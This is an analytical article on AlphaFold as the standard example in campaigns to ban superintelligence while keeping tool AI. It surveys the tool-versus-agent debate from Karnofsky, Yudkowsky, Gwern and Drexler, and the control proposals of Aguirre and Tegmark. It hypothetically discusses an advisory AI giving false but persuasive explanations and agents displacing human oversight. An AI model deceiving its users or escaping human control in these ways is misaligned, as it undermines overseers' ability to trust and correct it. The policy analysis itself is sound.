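# AlphaFold in campaigns to halt superintelligence while keeping tool AI

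## What AlphaFold does and what it is asked to prove

AlphaFold is a family of artificial intelligence systems that predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. It was built by the London laboratory DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, and the name without a number usually refers to AlphaFold 2, the 2020 version. Some campaigners want governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. When others worry that the world would lose the benefits of AI under a ban, these campaigners often reply that specialised tools can supply those benefits, and AlphaFold is their standard example. How well it supports their argument depends on what the system does and on what DeepMind needed to build it.

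### Protein structure

Proteins perform most of the functions in living cells, such as carrying oxygen, speeding up chemical reactions and fighting infections. Each protein is a chain of a few dozen to several thousand amino acids, small molecules that come in about twenty kinds. The chain folds up in the cell, and its shape largely determines what the protein can do. Nearly all drugs work by attaching to a protein, for instance by fitting into a pocket in it. Biologists call the positions of the atoms in the folded chain the protein's structure.

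Genome sequencing gives the order of a protein's amino acids for a few cents, as Michael Nielsen (2023) pointed out in *How is AI impacting science?*. Finding the protein's shape is harder, because a protein is only some nanometres across. In the classic method, X-ray crystallography, researchers grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it, and work out the positions of the atoms from the angles at which the rays bounce off. John Kendrew and his colleagues unveiled the first model of a protein in 1958, after more than two decades of work. It showed myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle. McDonough (2024), in *Did AI Solve the Protein-Folding Problem?*, recounts that Kendrew failed to grow good enough crystals from penguin, tortoise and porpoise meat before he succeeded with sperm whale.

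Laboratories have become much faster since, but a single structure can still take months or years. By 2021 they had worked out the structures of around 100,000 different proteins, while billions of protein sequences were known. Even for human proteins, decades of experiments had covered only 17% of the amino acids, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021).

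In the 1960s Christian Anfinsen showed that a protein's amino acid sequence determines its final shape, which gave researchers good reason to hope they could compute the shape from the sequence. Trying possible shapes at random would take far too long (McDonough gives a figure of 10<sup>52</sup> years for a chain of a hundred amino acids), and simulating the physics proved too demanding even for proteins of moderate size.

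### From sequence to structure

AlphaFold 2 is a neural network with 93 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A user supplies the amino-acid sequence of one protein. Standard search programs then find related sequences in public databases, such as the same protein in other species, and align them with the user's sequence. The network receives this alignment, along with a few structures of similar proteins if laboratories have solved any.

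The related sequences contain evidence of the protein's shape. If two amino acids sit far apart along the chain, but a change in one tends to go with a change in the other across many species, they are probably neighbours in the folded protein, and evolution probably kept only the pairs that still fit together. Enough such pairs give a rough map of which parts of the chain lie close to each other.

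*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how the network handles this material in two stages. In the first, it maintains one table for the aligned sequences and another with an entry for every pair of amino acids. Forty-eight successive blocks update both tables and pass information between them. The pair table has to be geometrically consistent, since if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C. The network therefore uses two sides of a triangle to correct the third. In the second stage, it treats each amino acid as a free-floating rigid piece, starts all the pieces at the same point, and shifts and turns them into position. The result then goes back through the network several times for refinement.

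AlphaFold predicts the coordinates of every atom in a protein except the hydrogens, and gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. On 10,795 protein chains whose structures laboratories solved after the training data ended, the score correlated with the true accuracy at 0.76, so a biologist has a fair idea which parts of a prediction to trust.

DeepMind trained the network on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where structural biologists have deposited their results since the 1970s. The archive held about 170,000 structures at the time. During training, the network's parameters were adjusted until the predicted atom positions matched those in the deposited structures. DeepMind then ran the trained network on about 350,000 more sequences and retrained it from scratch on a mixture of real structures and the more confident predictions. The final training run used 128 cores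 of Google's own AI chips for about eleven days.

It is less clear than people often assume how much AlphaFold's success depended on the size of the archive. Nielsen reports that OpenFold, an open-source near-copy of AlphaFold 2, performed comparably to the full version when its developers retrained it on a random 10,000 structures. With only 1,000, it still slightly beat the first AlphaFold, from 2018. The same approach might therefore work well in a field with a smaller archive. But OpenFold inherited a design that DeepMind had refined using the whole archive, and a new field would not have that head start.

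AlphaFold became famous for its results in CASP14, the 2020 round of a contest that structural biologists have run every two years since 1994. The organisers hand out the sequences of around 100 proteins whose structures laboratories are working out and have not yet published. About 100 teams submit predictions, and independent scientists compare these with the measurements. AlphaFold 2's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method had a median error of 2.8. These figures leave out the worst-fitting 5% of each protein. Nielsen puts AlphaFold's error at 1.5 when that 5% is included.

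AlphaFold scored above 90 on the contest's 100-point scale for about two thirds of the proteins. According to CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020), the differences between prediction and experiment above 90 are about the size of the errors in the experiments themselves. AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in the hardest category, proteins with few known relatives, where winners through the 2010s had typically scored between 30 and 50.

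AlphaFold's accuracy drops sharply when its search finds fewer than about 30 related sequences, and the network does poorly on proteins whose shape depends mostly on contact with chains unlike their own. The CASP contest also tested single proteins, whereas many proteins work as parts of larger assemblies and change shape as they do so. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, said in 2020 that AlphaFold had "largely solved" structure prediction. He still considers several such problems open, Randolph (2026) reports in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*.

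Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI, a European public research institute, run the *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*, which holds over 260 million predicted protein structures that anyone can use for free. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues, 2025) reports 4.5 million users. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) reports that it substantially beat strong specialist methods in all but one category. Also in 2024, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind received half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein structure prediction, and David Baker received the other half for designing new proteins.

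### One task, and no goals of its own

AlphaFold's place in the policy argument depends on several terms. Narrow AI is trained for one task or a small family of tasks, and developers must retrain it for others. General-purpose AI, such as a chatbot, can do many kinds of task, including some nobody specifically trained it for. An autonomous general agent is a general-purpose AI that plans and acts towards goals with little human direction. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an agenda for technical safety research, gives the example of systems that carry out complex tasks by controlling a computer.

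Narrowness and autonomy are separate properties, though people tend to confuse them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* leaves self-driving cars out of its scope because they are narrow, yet they act in the world without anyone telling them what to do next. A chatbot that only answers questions is broad but hardly autonomous.

AlphaFold 2 is narrow, and it isn't autonomous. It predicts a protein's structure from its sequence, and to get good predictions of how proteins join together, DeepMind had to train a separate version. It was trained to match the structures in the archive, but it pursues no goal in the world and stops once it has computed a structure. A person decides which protein to run, whether to trust the prediction and what to do with it. Biologists commonly treat the prediction as a starting point for experiments that could otherwise have taken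 months longer.

Tool AI, the term campaigners favour, means AI that people use and control as an instrument. Writers disagree over whether a tool must be narrow. The 2025 version of Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* lists AlphaFold under narrow AI and has a separate entry for tool AI, which can include general-purpose systems as long as humans are certain to stay in control. AlphaFold is a tool under either definition. A coding assistant is a tool only under Aguirre's, if at all, so AlphaFold's success is weak evidence about what such assistants would deliver or how safe they would be.

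AlphaFold 3 is harder to classify than its predecessor. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described narrow AI as trained for a specific task, with correspondingly limited knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, listed AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose AI, in the same table as chatbots and AI agents, because people can adapt models of this type to a variety of tasks. This stretches the usual meaning of the term, since AlphaFold 3 only predicts the structures of molecules. But if legislators used the report's definition in a ban, the ban would cover a system that campaigners promise to spare.

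There is more agreement about how good AlphaFold is. A widely used scheme, the "Levels of AGI", sorts AI systems by performance and breadth. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces its table, which lists AlphaFold as a narrow system in the top row, for systems that outperform all humans. The general column of that row holds artificial superintelligence, marked as not yet achieved. The campaigners in effect want the narrow systems in that row but not the general ones. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also calls AlphaFold superhuman at its one task. That comparison is with scientists who predict structures. At CASP14, AlphaFold competed against other modelling teams, and the predictions were judged against laboratory measurements.

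### Four claims

People who cite AlphaFold against the need for superintelligence may have any of four claims in mind, and they do not always say which.

1. The possibility claim: AI can beat human experts at a hard scientific task without being general or autonomous.
2. The coverage claim: enough important problems resemble protein structure prediction for such tools to deliver most of what people want from AI.
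3. The cost claim: what is lost by forgoing autonomous general agents is small, or only delayed.
4. The separation claim: a halt to autonomous general agents and superintelligence can leave developers free to go on building tools like AlphaFold.

One instance is enough to establish the possibility claim, and AlphaFold 2 at CASP14 is that instance.

The coverage claim is about all the other problems, and AlphaFold is weak evidence for it because DeepMind picked a problem that was unusually easy to test. The question was clearly defined, laboratories could check every answer, a public archive of solved cases already existed, and a blind contest was in place to score predictions. Moult told Randolph that the company chose the problem because it could show cleanly whether it had succeeded. AlphaFold's success therefore tells us little about how common such problems are. In 2023 an audience member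 raised this difficulty with Nielsen, asking how useful AI would be where clean data are scarce. Nielsen had become optimistic, but his reason does not help the campaigners. His intuition was that large general models, trained on many kinds of data, would gradually outperform special-purpose systems. If he is right, AI may well cover the messier problems, but the AI that does so will be general-purpose.

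AlphaFold's record in research and medicine shows what one narrow system has delivered, but assessing the claim about what a halt would lose also requires some idea of what agents would have added.

AlphaFold offers mixed evidence on whether narrow AI can be separated from general-purpose AI. Its final training run was modest, using 128 chip cores for eleven days, whereas developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A rule that applied only to very large training runs would leave room for something like AlphaFold 2. But part of AlphaFold's training is a fill-in-the-blank exercise taken from language models, and the company that built it also builds general-purpose AI. Companies can also abandon narrow projects without a ban. In 2026 Google DeepMind dissolved the dedicated AlphaFold team, and *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning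 AlphaFold project* (Moon, 2026) linked the decision to the company's focus on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. AlphaFold's database and prediction server remain available.

The first claim can hold while the other three fail. Suppose a biologist is studying a protein that switches between two shapes as it works. AlphaFold 2 predicts one shape, of the kind most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, to within the width of an atom, so the first claim holds. But suppose nobody has an archive of shape changes on which to train a second AlphaFold, and only an agent that designs and runs its own experiments could find the other shape. Then the coverage claim fails for the biologist's question. The cost claim also fails if a treatment depends on the answer and no slower route leads to it. The separation claim fails if regulators cannot tell the training of such an agent from the training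 of a harmless tool, because they must then stop both or neither.

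## 2012 to 2024: how AlphaFold became the example for tool AI

The argument that people can have the benefits of AI without building agents is older than AlphaFold. It began as a dispute over how to build a general intelligence safely, and neither side could cite a superhuman scientific system. Campaigners adopted the argument after 2023, with its difficulties still unsolved. They were slow to mention AlphaFold. The main texts up to the end of 2024 refer to it only twice, once in a footnote and once, unnamed, as the winner of a Nobel Prize.

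### Google Maps as the model

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a small research charity, to donors. The institute expected someone eventually to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it meant a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. It expected the machine to pursue some goal in the world, and wanted to work out beforehand how to give it one that people could live with. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky 2012) put the chance of a disastrous result above 90%, even if a hundred of the world's best experts had checked the design, and proposed building the machine as a tool instead. Karnofsky had already argued over the idea by phone with Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute, and they published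 an edited transcript (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011).

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and traffic and shows the best one to a driver, who can take it or ask for another. In his account, tools and agents both calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given the data they have, but they differ in the last step. An agent carries out the action, while a tool shows a person the action, what would probably follow from it and which alternatives also scored well. Programmers can leave out the step that carries out the action wherever they can separate it from the calculation. Karnofsky believed that this would hold even for an AGI, and that a "tool-AGI" would be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent.

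AlphaFold is further from being an agent than Google Maps is. Google Maps ranks things a person might do, whereas AlphaFold describes a molecule, and its calculation involves no actions. But Karnofsky was talking about a general intelligence whose reasoning its users could inspect. AlphaFold handles one kind of question, and it gives biologists a confidence score for a predicted shape but no reasons for it. It therefore supports only the part of the proposal that was never much in doubt, that specialised programs can run as tools, and Karnofsky could already name several that did.

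Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, replied within a few months. He thought the step where the tool explains its plan was harder than it sounded. A program that explains things to a person has to model that person and choose among possible explanations, and somebody has to specify what makes one explanation better than another. If an explanation scores well whenever the person ends up with a good outcome, a false explanation that leads to that outcome scores well too. He also doubted that people could check the advice once the problems became hard enough. He used protein folding as an example, in which an AI recommends a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer and nobody can confirm that the chain would fold as the AI predicts.

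Eight years later, biologists could check that kind of prediction quite well. They could not follow AlphaFold's reasoning, but they could compare its predictions with laboratory measurements, as the CASP14 judges did. This works because a protein has a shape whether or not anyone predicts it. Many of the questions people would ask a general adviser can't be checked this way. Nobody can measure whether a negotiation plan is good before somebody acts on it, and even in Yudkowsky's example, only a clinical trial could show that the protein cures cancer.

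Yudkowsky listed four parts of a general planning tool that Karnofsky had left unexplained: a grasp of what the user wants, a model of the world, a planner, and a way of explaining the plan. AlphaFold has no planner and no model of its user, and its model of the world covers only molecules. These limits are a good reason to think AlphaFold is safe, but they also mean that its safety is very little evidence about whether a general adviser would be safe.

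In 2012, some people objected to Karnofsky that programmers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He answered that the remedy would then be security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. His answer anticipates the later campaigns. It is an early form of the separation claim because it assumes that somebody can block agents and leave tools alone.

### Why users might prefer agents

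Karnofsky expected AGI to arrive as a tool because practically all the software he knew of could run as one. Yudkowsky disputed this description of software. A car adjusts its own fuel mix, and a trading program places orders within microseconds. Programs wait for a person only where the person's judgement is worth the delay. The essayist Gwern Branwen generalised this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which he first published in 2016 and extended for years. He argues that agents will beat tools in the market and will also be more intelligent.

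The market argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the steps left unimproved limit how much a process can speed up. If one step takes up 10% of the time, making it instantaneous saves only 10%. Where the AI is fast, the slowest step is often the person who approves its output. In Gwern's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, so the firm can at most double its speed while it keeps the overseer. He makes a similar point about chess contests between teams of a person and a program. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves, but by about 2007 the human partners were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick. He also argues that customers want results and only put up with advice, just as a driver with good directions would rather already be at the destination.

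Gwern's argument for replacing people with agents doesn't apply to AlphaFold itself, because no person takes part in its calculation. But a drug company wants protein structures only as a step towards a drug. If finding a structure used to take one year of a ten-year project, AlphaFold saves at most that year. The other nine still go on choosing targets, designing molecules, planning experiments and interpreting the results, and Gwern's argument does apply to the people who do this work. If the company replaces them with a general agent, the agent will run AlphaFold much as they did. AlphaFold will be as harmless as before, but no person will be using it. A world full of agents would probably use AlphaFold more than ours does, so AlphaFold's existence is poor evidence that people will be content with tools.

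Gwern's argument about intelligence starts from a short proof. An agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions, and so act as a tool. It should therefore match a tool where acting is useless and do better where acting helps, provided that it has enough data to learn which situation it is in. Gwern's definition of acting includes choosing which part of an input to concentrate on, how long to compute, which examples to train on and what new data to collect. He cites AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which reached professional strength by learning to predict moves from records of human games but surpassed humans only after playing against itself.

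AlphaFold 2 came from the same laboratory and reached the top of its field without anything like self-play. It learned from an archive and then from its own more confident predictions. This is consistent with Gwern's proof, which allows for a tie where acting is useless, and protein structure prediction is close to such a case. Most of what the network needs is in the sequence, its relatives and the archive, and a program could do little in the world, while making a prediction, to improve it. Gwern could also say that AlphaFold takes many actions in his sense, since its layers learn which parts of their input to attend to. That seems right, but these actions take place inside a calculation and threaten nobody. If they count, Gwern has shown that good tools make internal choices, which is a much weaker conclusion than that they drift towards autonomy in the outside world.

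Gwern's argument is stronger where AlphaFold is weak. A tool gives its best guess from the data it has, and Gwern thinks more data of the same kind will often not help much. AlphaFold learned from the proteins that people chose and managed to measure, and it does worse on the kinds that are scarce in that data. A system that picked the next protein, ordered the experiment and learned from the result might fill the gaps faster. Such a system need not be a general agent or act without permission. Karnofsky had described a tool that reports which further data would be useful and why, and leaves the collecting to people. AlphaFold doesn't show how much progress a laboratory loses when people make the final choice of experiments, because structural biologists had spent decades collecting the data before DeepMind started.

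Two related arguments don't apply to AlphaFold. *Tools want to become agents* describes an AI whose only job is to find the best plan for reaching a goal with its owner's resources. The most powerful of those resources is the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let the AI act. AlphaFold produces no plans, so the problem does not arise. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the more recent argument that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. AlphaFold became far more effective between 2018 and 2024 without acquiring any drive. However, the page is mainly about language models, which developers train on long, open-ended tasks where persistence helps. AlphaFold shows that the tendency isn't universal, but it doesn't show what happens to systems trained in that way.

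### Many services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, offered another alternative to the single powerful agent in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He expected advanced AI to arrive as a growing collection of services, each doing a bounded job and then stopping. The collection as a whole would provide general abilities, including the ability to develop new services, without any single system needing them all. Gwern links to the report and summarizes its prediction as narrow tools winning economically despite the benefits of agency. Drexler did not think that agents were impossible or harmless. He wrote, in a remark quoted in the forum post *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, that the importance of worries about agents was "assumed, not debated".

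AlphaFold fits Drexler's picture better than Karnofsky's. It does one job, stops, and serves millions of users through a public database. But Drexler's picture depends on new services being easy to add, and AlphaFold took an expert team several years. Even a closely related task needed a separately trained version. If every service takes that much work, the collection will grow slowly and have large gaps. Drexler's answer was that AI would automate much of the development. That might well work, but an AI that could produce a new AlphaFold for any field on request would itself be a powerful system, and automated AI research is one of the main things campaigners for a halt fear.

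Another question is who would choose the services if single agents were easier to build and more powerful. Drexler and Gwern both predicted what competition would favour. Later campaigners wanted governments to change the terms of that competition, so Gwern's argument is less damaging to them than it first appears. He conceded that regulation could slow agents down, though he thought "the pressure will always be there". A law that permits only tools would face that pressure for as long as it was in force.

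### A footnote

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to the institute's *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap* (2024). The letter states that it is not calling for a pause on AI development in general, which is the separation claim in its simplest form, but it does not mention AlphaFold or give any scientific tool as an example of what would continue.

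Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the institute, asked for much more than six months. His essay *Close the Gates* (Aguirre, 2024), first published in November 2023 and revised the following year, proposes an indefinite limit on the computation used to train a single neural network, and another on how fast such a network may run. The training limit is measured in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations by a computer. Aguirre places the "Gates" of his title at about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs, roughly what GPT-4 took to train. Developers could keep improving systems within these limits but would not build any that exceed them.

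The 2024 text mentions AlphaFold only once, in a footnote to Aguirre's statement that some of the most capable AI systems, including those for scientific prediction, are much narrower than chatbots and well inside the Gates in terms of computation. The footnote adds that AlphaFold used "only 100,000th of GPT-4's FLOP number". That fraction is probably too small. AlphaFold 2's final training run comes to a little under 10<sup>22</sup> operations if the chips ran at top speed, and Aguirre's own estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so one part in a few thousand is a safer figure. His point still holds, since AlphaFold would be far below a limit set near GPT-4's level.

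Aguirre used AlphaFold to support a specific form of the separation claim, that a regulator who counts operations can stop the largest general systems without stopping AlphaFold. AlphaFold illustrates this well, but it is less clear that the count would keep dangerous systems out. Aguirre expects better algorithms, training methods and data to yield considerably more capable systems from the same amount of computation, and he offers this as reassurance that people would not miss much inside the Gates. But the same improvements would let developers build more dangerous general systems under the limit, so the limit would have to move down over time, towards the tools it was meant to spare.

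Aguirre also made the coverage claim, arguing that humanity could get nearly all the benefits it really wants from systems inside the Gates. He based this mostly on general-purpose AI of GPT-4's generation. He quoted Michael Webb, an economist formerly at DeepMind, who thought existing models were enough to power 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth". Aguirre suggested using half of a permitted training budget on general ability and the other half on making the system superhuman in a narrower range of tasks. He also suggested joining general and specialised systems, with people able to read the messages that pass between the parts, and named Drexler's services as one version of the idea. He admitted that such arrangements may take more work and deliver less than one huge agent, which is why he wanted a limit that would make the huge agent unavailable.

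AlphaFold is an example of a part in such an arrangement, but looking at one part doesn't show whether people would control the whole. Aguirre wanted no single opaque component to be both very general and superhumanly capable, though he accepted that the whole could be both. Control would then depend on whether people could keep up with the messages between the parts and understand them. AlphaFold alone doesn't raise this problem, because it answers one question and stops, and nobody has to read messages between it and another AI.

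He acknowledged the limits of narrow systems in another footnote, on self-driving cars. Driving looks like a narrow task, and fairly small systems can do it most of the time, but making them reliable enough for the road takes broad knowledge of the world. Some problems that look suited to a system like AlphaFold may also require such knowledge.

Aguirre listed things people might want from AI beyond the Gates, including cures for many or all diseases, the reversal of ageing and fusion power, along with more dangerous items such as designer organisms and nanotechnology. He thought AI inside the Gates could achieve many of them, though probably more slowly. He argued that if some benefit really did need superhuman general AI, humanity could pursue it later, whereas it could not undo a disaster. This is a serious argument for delay, though it does not involve AlphaFold. It leaves the length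 of the delay open, and people who die of a disease in the meantime will not be among those who "still get to reap the rewards".

### An unnamed Nobel Prize

In October 2024 Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and the president of the Future of Life Institute, published *The Hopium Wars*, an essay arguing that the United States should not race China to AGI. He proposed a "tool AI strategy" instead and wrote, "Tool AI just won the Nobel Prize for its potential to revolutionize medicine."

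Tegmark did not name AlphaFold, but he almost certainly meant it. The physics prize that month also went to AI researchers, for early work on neural networks, but his mention of medicine suggests the chemistry prize. Hassabis and Manyika (2024), in *AI will help us understand the very fabric of reality*, confirm that the year's chemistry prize recognised AlphaFold. Tegmark's description of the prize is loose, though. The Nobel committee honoured an existing scientific achievement, and Tegmark added the potential to revolutionise medicine. The coverage and cost claims both depend on that potential being realised.

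Tegmark's definition of tool AI in *The Hopium Wars* covers any AI that stays under human control and is useful for a particular purpose, which is a wider category than the AlphaFold example suggests. He counted self-driving cars and today's military AI as tools, and he would count AGI as one too if somebody learned to control it. This breadth makes it easier to believe his claim that tool AI can do almost everything people are currently excited about using AI for. But it also means that AlphaFold represents only one part of the category. It is weak evidence that tool AI can deliver the customised education and more efficient production of goods that Tegmark also promised, and he offered no separate evidence for those.

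Tegmark also argued that AGI would add little for now beyond what tools could deliver, and that it would be worth waiting another couple of decades for. To keep the two apart, he proposed safety standards like those for medicines and aircraft. Developers would have to give regulators a quantitative estimate of the risk, as jet engine makers do, before anyone could deploy an AGI. He also proposed limits on developing uncontrollable AGI, like those on research that could cause a pandemic. Tegmark based the distinction on controllability, whereas Aguirre had based it on computation. AlphaFold would pass either test, but Tegmark's is much harder to apply to general assistants, because it requires someone to measure how controllable they are.

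Nextgov's *'Team Human' vs. AI* reports that Tegmark called AGI "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable" on 12 November 2024 at Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon. "Unnecessary" corresponds to the coverage and cost claims, and "preventable" to the separation claim. Nextgov's account does not mention AlphaFold, and its examples of what tool AI could do are general, such as curing diseases and addressing climate change. Tegmark answered critics who think beneficial AI can't be separated from harmful AI by comparing AI with biotechnology. He argued that governments restrict human cloning and still get vaccines, so companies that want unregulated AGI should not be able to make the useful tools conditional on it. Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt 'suicide race' of AGI* reports that, in a panel at the same event, he predicted the two countries would pressure others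 into a moratorium until the control problem was solved.

The biotechnology comparison is fair up to a point, but regulators can tell a cloned baby from a vaccine, and Tegmark's own technical proposal shows why AI is harder. He suggested that people write a specification for the tool they want, then have a powerful, untrusted AI write the code and a mathematical proof that the code meets the specification. People would only need to check the proof, which is much easier than finding it. AlphaFold was not built this way, and perhaps could not have been. No one can write down in advance the right shape for every protein, so DeepMind used an archive of examples instead of a specification, and the evidence that the network works comes from measurements. The proposal also relies on a powerful general system to write every tool, so a country that wanted its tools made this way could not halt general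 AI altogether. It would have to keep a general AI that was capable enough to write the tools but still safe.

A week later, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to build AGI. Tegmark replied on 20 November in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024) that the country should build "game-changing Tool AI" to strengthen its industry, science, education, healthcare and defence, but he named no system. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter that month, *Tool AI > Uncontrollable AGI*, repeated the message that tools could bring the benefits of advanced AI without its catastrophic risks. It did not mention AlphaFold either. AlphaFold first got its own place in the argument in the 2025 version of Aguirre's essay.

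### What a real system added

Before AlphaFold, people who argued for tool AI had no example that was both real and impressive. Google Maps plans routes better than most people, but nobody expected it to transform biology. A tool-AGI might have done so, but it was only an idea, and Yudkowsky could reasonably complain that nobody had specified it. AlphaFold has no goals, and it solved most of a problem that had defeated biologists for half a century. Sceptics can no longer say that work of that difficulty requires an agent. They have to argue instead that few problems are like the one AlphaFold worked on, or that competitors will put agents in charge of the tools.

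Karnofsky and Yudkowsky's original disagreement was about whether people could have a general intelligence that only advises. AlphaFold is not general, so it is not evidence for either side. That question still matters to the campaigners because Tegmark's definition of a tool allows general assistants, and the benefits Aguirre promises depend on them. Yudkowsky's worry about how a system chooses what to tell its user applies to these assistants, and much of their advice can't be checked the way AlphaFold's predictions can be checked against crystal structures.

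## March 2025: AlphaFold in "Keep the Future Human"

In March 2025 Aguirre published a much longer edition of his essay under a new title, *Keep the Future Human*. In the 2023 and 2024 editions, he had proposed closing the "Gates" by limiting computation. He kept those limits, but now attributed the danger to a combination of three properties, of which AlphaFold has one. He wanted the law to treat an AI system according to how many of the three it has.

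### Three properties

The properties are autonomy, generality and intelligence, and Aguirre uses "intelligence" to mean competence at cognitive tasks. He suggests reading AGI as "Autonomous-General-Intelligence" and thinks only humans so far combine all three at a high level.

People keep some control over a system that lacks autonomy, generality or competence. If it isn't autonomous, a person has to act on its output and can refuse. A narrow system can't work outside its field, and nobody will give an incompetent one the job. A system with all three properties can replace a worker and run much faster than anyone could supervise. In July 2025, on the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *AI*, Aguirre called autonomy and control "almost antithetical", because an autonomous system operates without the human input that control requires.

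This explains how AlphaFold can outperform every human predictor and still be far from what worries Aguirre. His argument is mainly about losing control, and he compares the difference between a tool and an AGI to that between a chainsaw and a pet tiger. He doesn't claim that everything outside the triple overlap is safe, and he expects tools to bring better scams, mass persuasion and large job losses.

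He proposes that developers count and report the computation they use, governments cap it, courts impose heavier liability on the most dangerous systems, and regulators license AI in tiers.

### Where AlphaFold appears

Aguirre mentions AlphaFold four times in the essay, each time briefly. A table of definitions lists it under narrow AI, next to chess programs and voice assistants. A footnote compares its computation with GPT-4's. An appendix on safety standards cites it once as an example of strong intelligence and once as an example of a system without strong generality.

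The same table describes Tool AI as a system that "combines human-competitive general-purpose AI, narrow AI, and guaranteed control", which makes AlphaFold one component of it. Later in the essay, Aguirre uses the term more broadly for any controllable instrument, and in that sense AlphaFold is a tool by itself.

However, his example of a capable, narrow and very controllable system is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo is closer to an agent than AlphaFold is, since it chooses moves to win, so it shows that people can control even a goal-directed system if it acts only on a Go board. But AlphaFold would have been better for persuading readers that they can do without AGI, because a Go program doesn't help cure diseases. In that part of the essay, AlphaFold appears only in the footnote.

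### AlphaFold and an agent under the same rules

Aguirre's safety standards sort systems by how many of the properties they have in a strong form. Strong intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks a system does best. Strong generality means a wide scope, success at tasks nobody deliberately trained the system for, and a significant ability to learn new ones. Strong autonomy means that the system can carry out long or complex real-world tasks without much human oversight, or that someone could easily make it able to.

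| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Risk tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Weak | Weak | Strong | 1 |
| GPT-4 | Weak | Strong | Weak | 1 |
| Self-driving car | Strong | Weak | Not rated | 1 or 2 |
| MuZero | Not rated | Strong | Strong | 2 or 3 |
| Expert-level autonomous general agent | Strong | Strong | Strong | 3 |

MuZero is a DeepMind program that learned several games without knowing their rules in advance. Most of the ratings are Aguirre's. He doesn't rate AlphaFold's autonomy, but he cites image classifiers as examples of systems without any, and AlphaFold is no more autonomous than they are.

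AlphaFold is in tier 1, the same tier as GPT-4, because the tier depends only on how many strong properties a system has. Developers in tier 1 could train freely. Before release, regulators might ask for a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough, depending on the risk and the intended use. In tier 3, developers would need approval before training. Release would require a kill switch that nobody can remove and a safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm.

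Suppose a drug company tells an autonomous general agent to find a treatment for a disease. The agent reads the literature, chooses a protein, runs AlphaFold on it, designs molecules and orders laboratory tests, and no one approves the individual steps. If it does this at expert level, Aguirre's liability rules would treat it as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, the legal category for things like explosives. Its makers would be liable for any harm even without proof that they had been careless, and every party responsible for the product would be liable for it. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence and, in the worst cases, face criminal penalties.

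Aguirre offers five exemptions, which he calls safe harbours, from this regime. A developer needs to show only that a system used little computation, or that it is weak, narrow, passive, or guaranteed to be safe and controllable. AlphaFold qualifies on three counts, since it is narrow, passive and took little computation to train. The computation exemption would be the easiest to claim, because a credible estimate is enough, while the other four require a safety case that an agency or a licensed auditor approves. A person harmed by AlphaFold could still sue Google DeepMind under the ordinary rules, but would have to prove fault.

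The drug company's agent is capable, general and autonomous, and nobody can yet guarantee that such a system is safe. It could still avoid strict liability under the computation harbour if its training took few enough operations. Aguirre sets the harbour's threshold at least ten times below his caps, so it could be as high as 10<sup>26</sup> operations for training. Only the licensing tiers would then apply to the agent. Lawmakers could close this gap by offering the computation harbour only to systems that lack at least one of the three properties. This would not affect AlphaFold.

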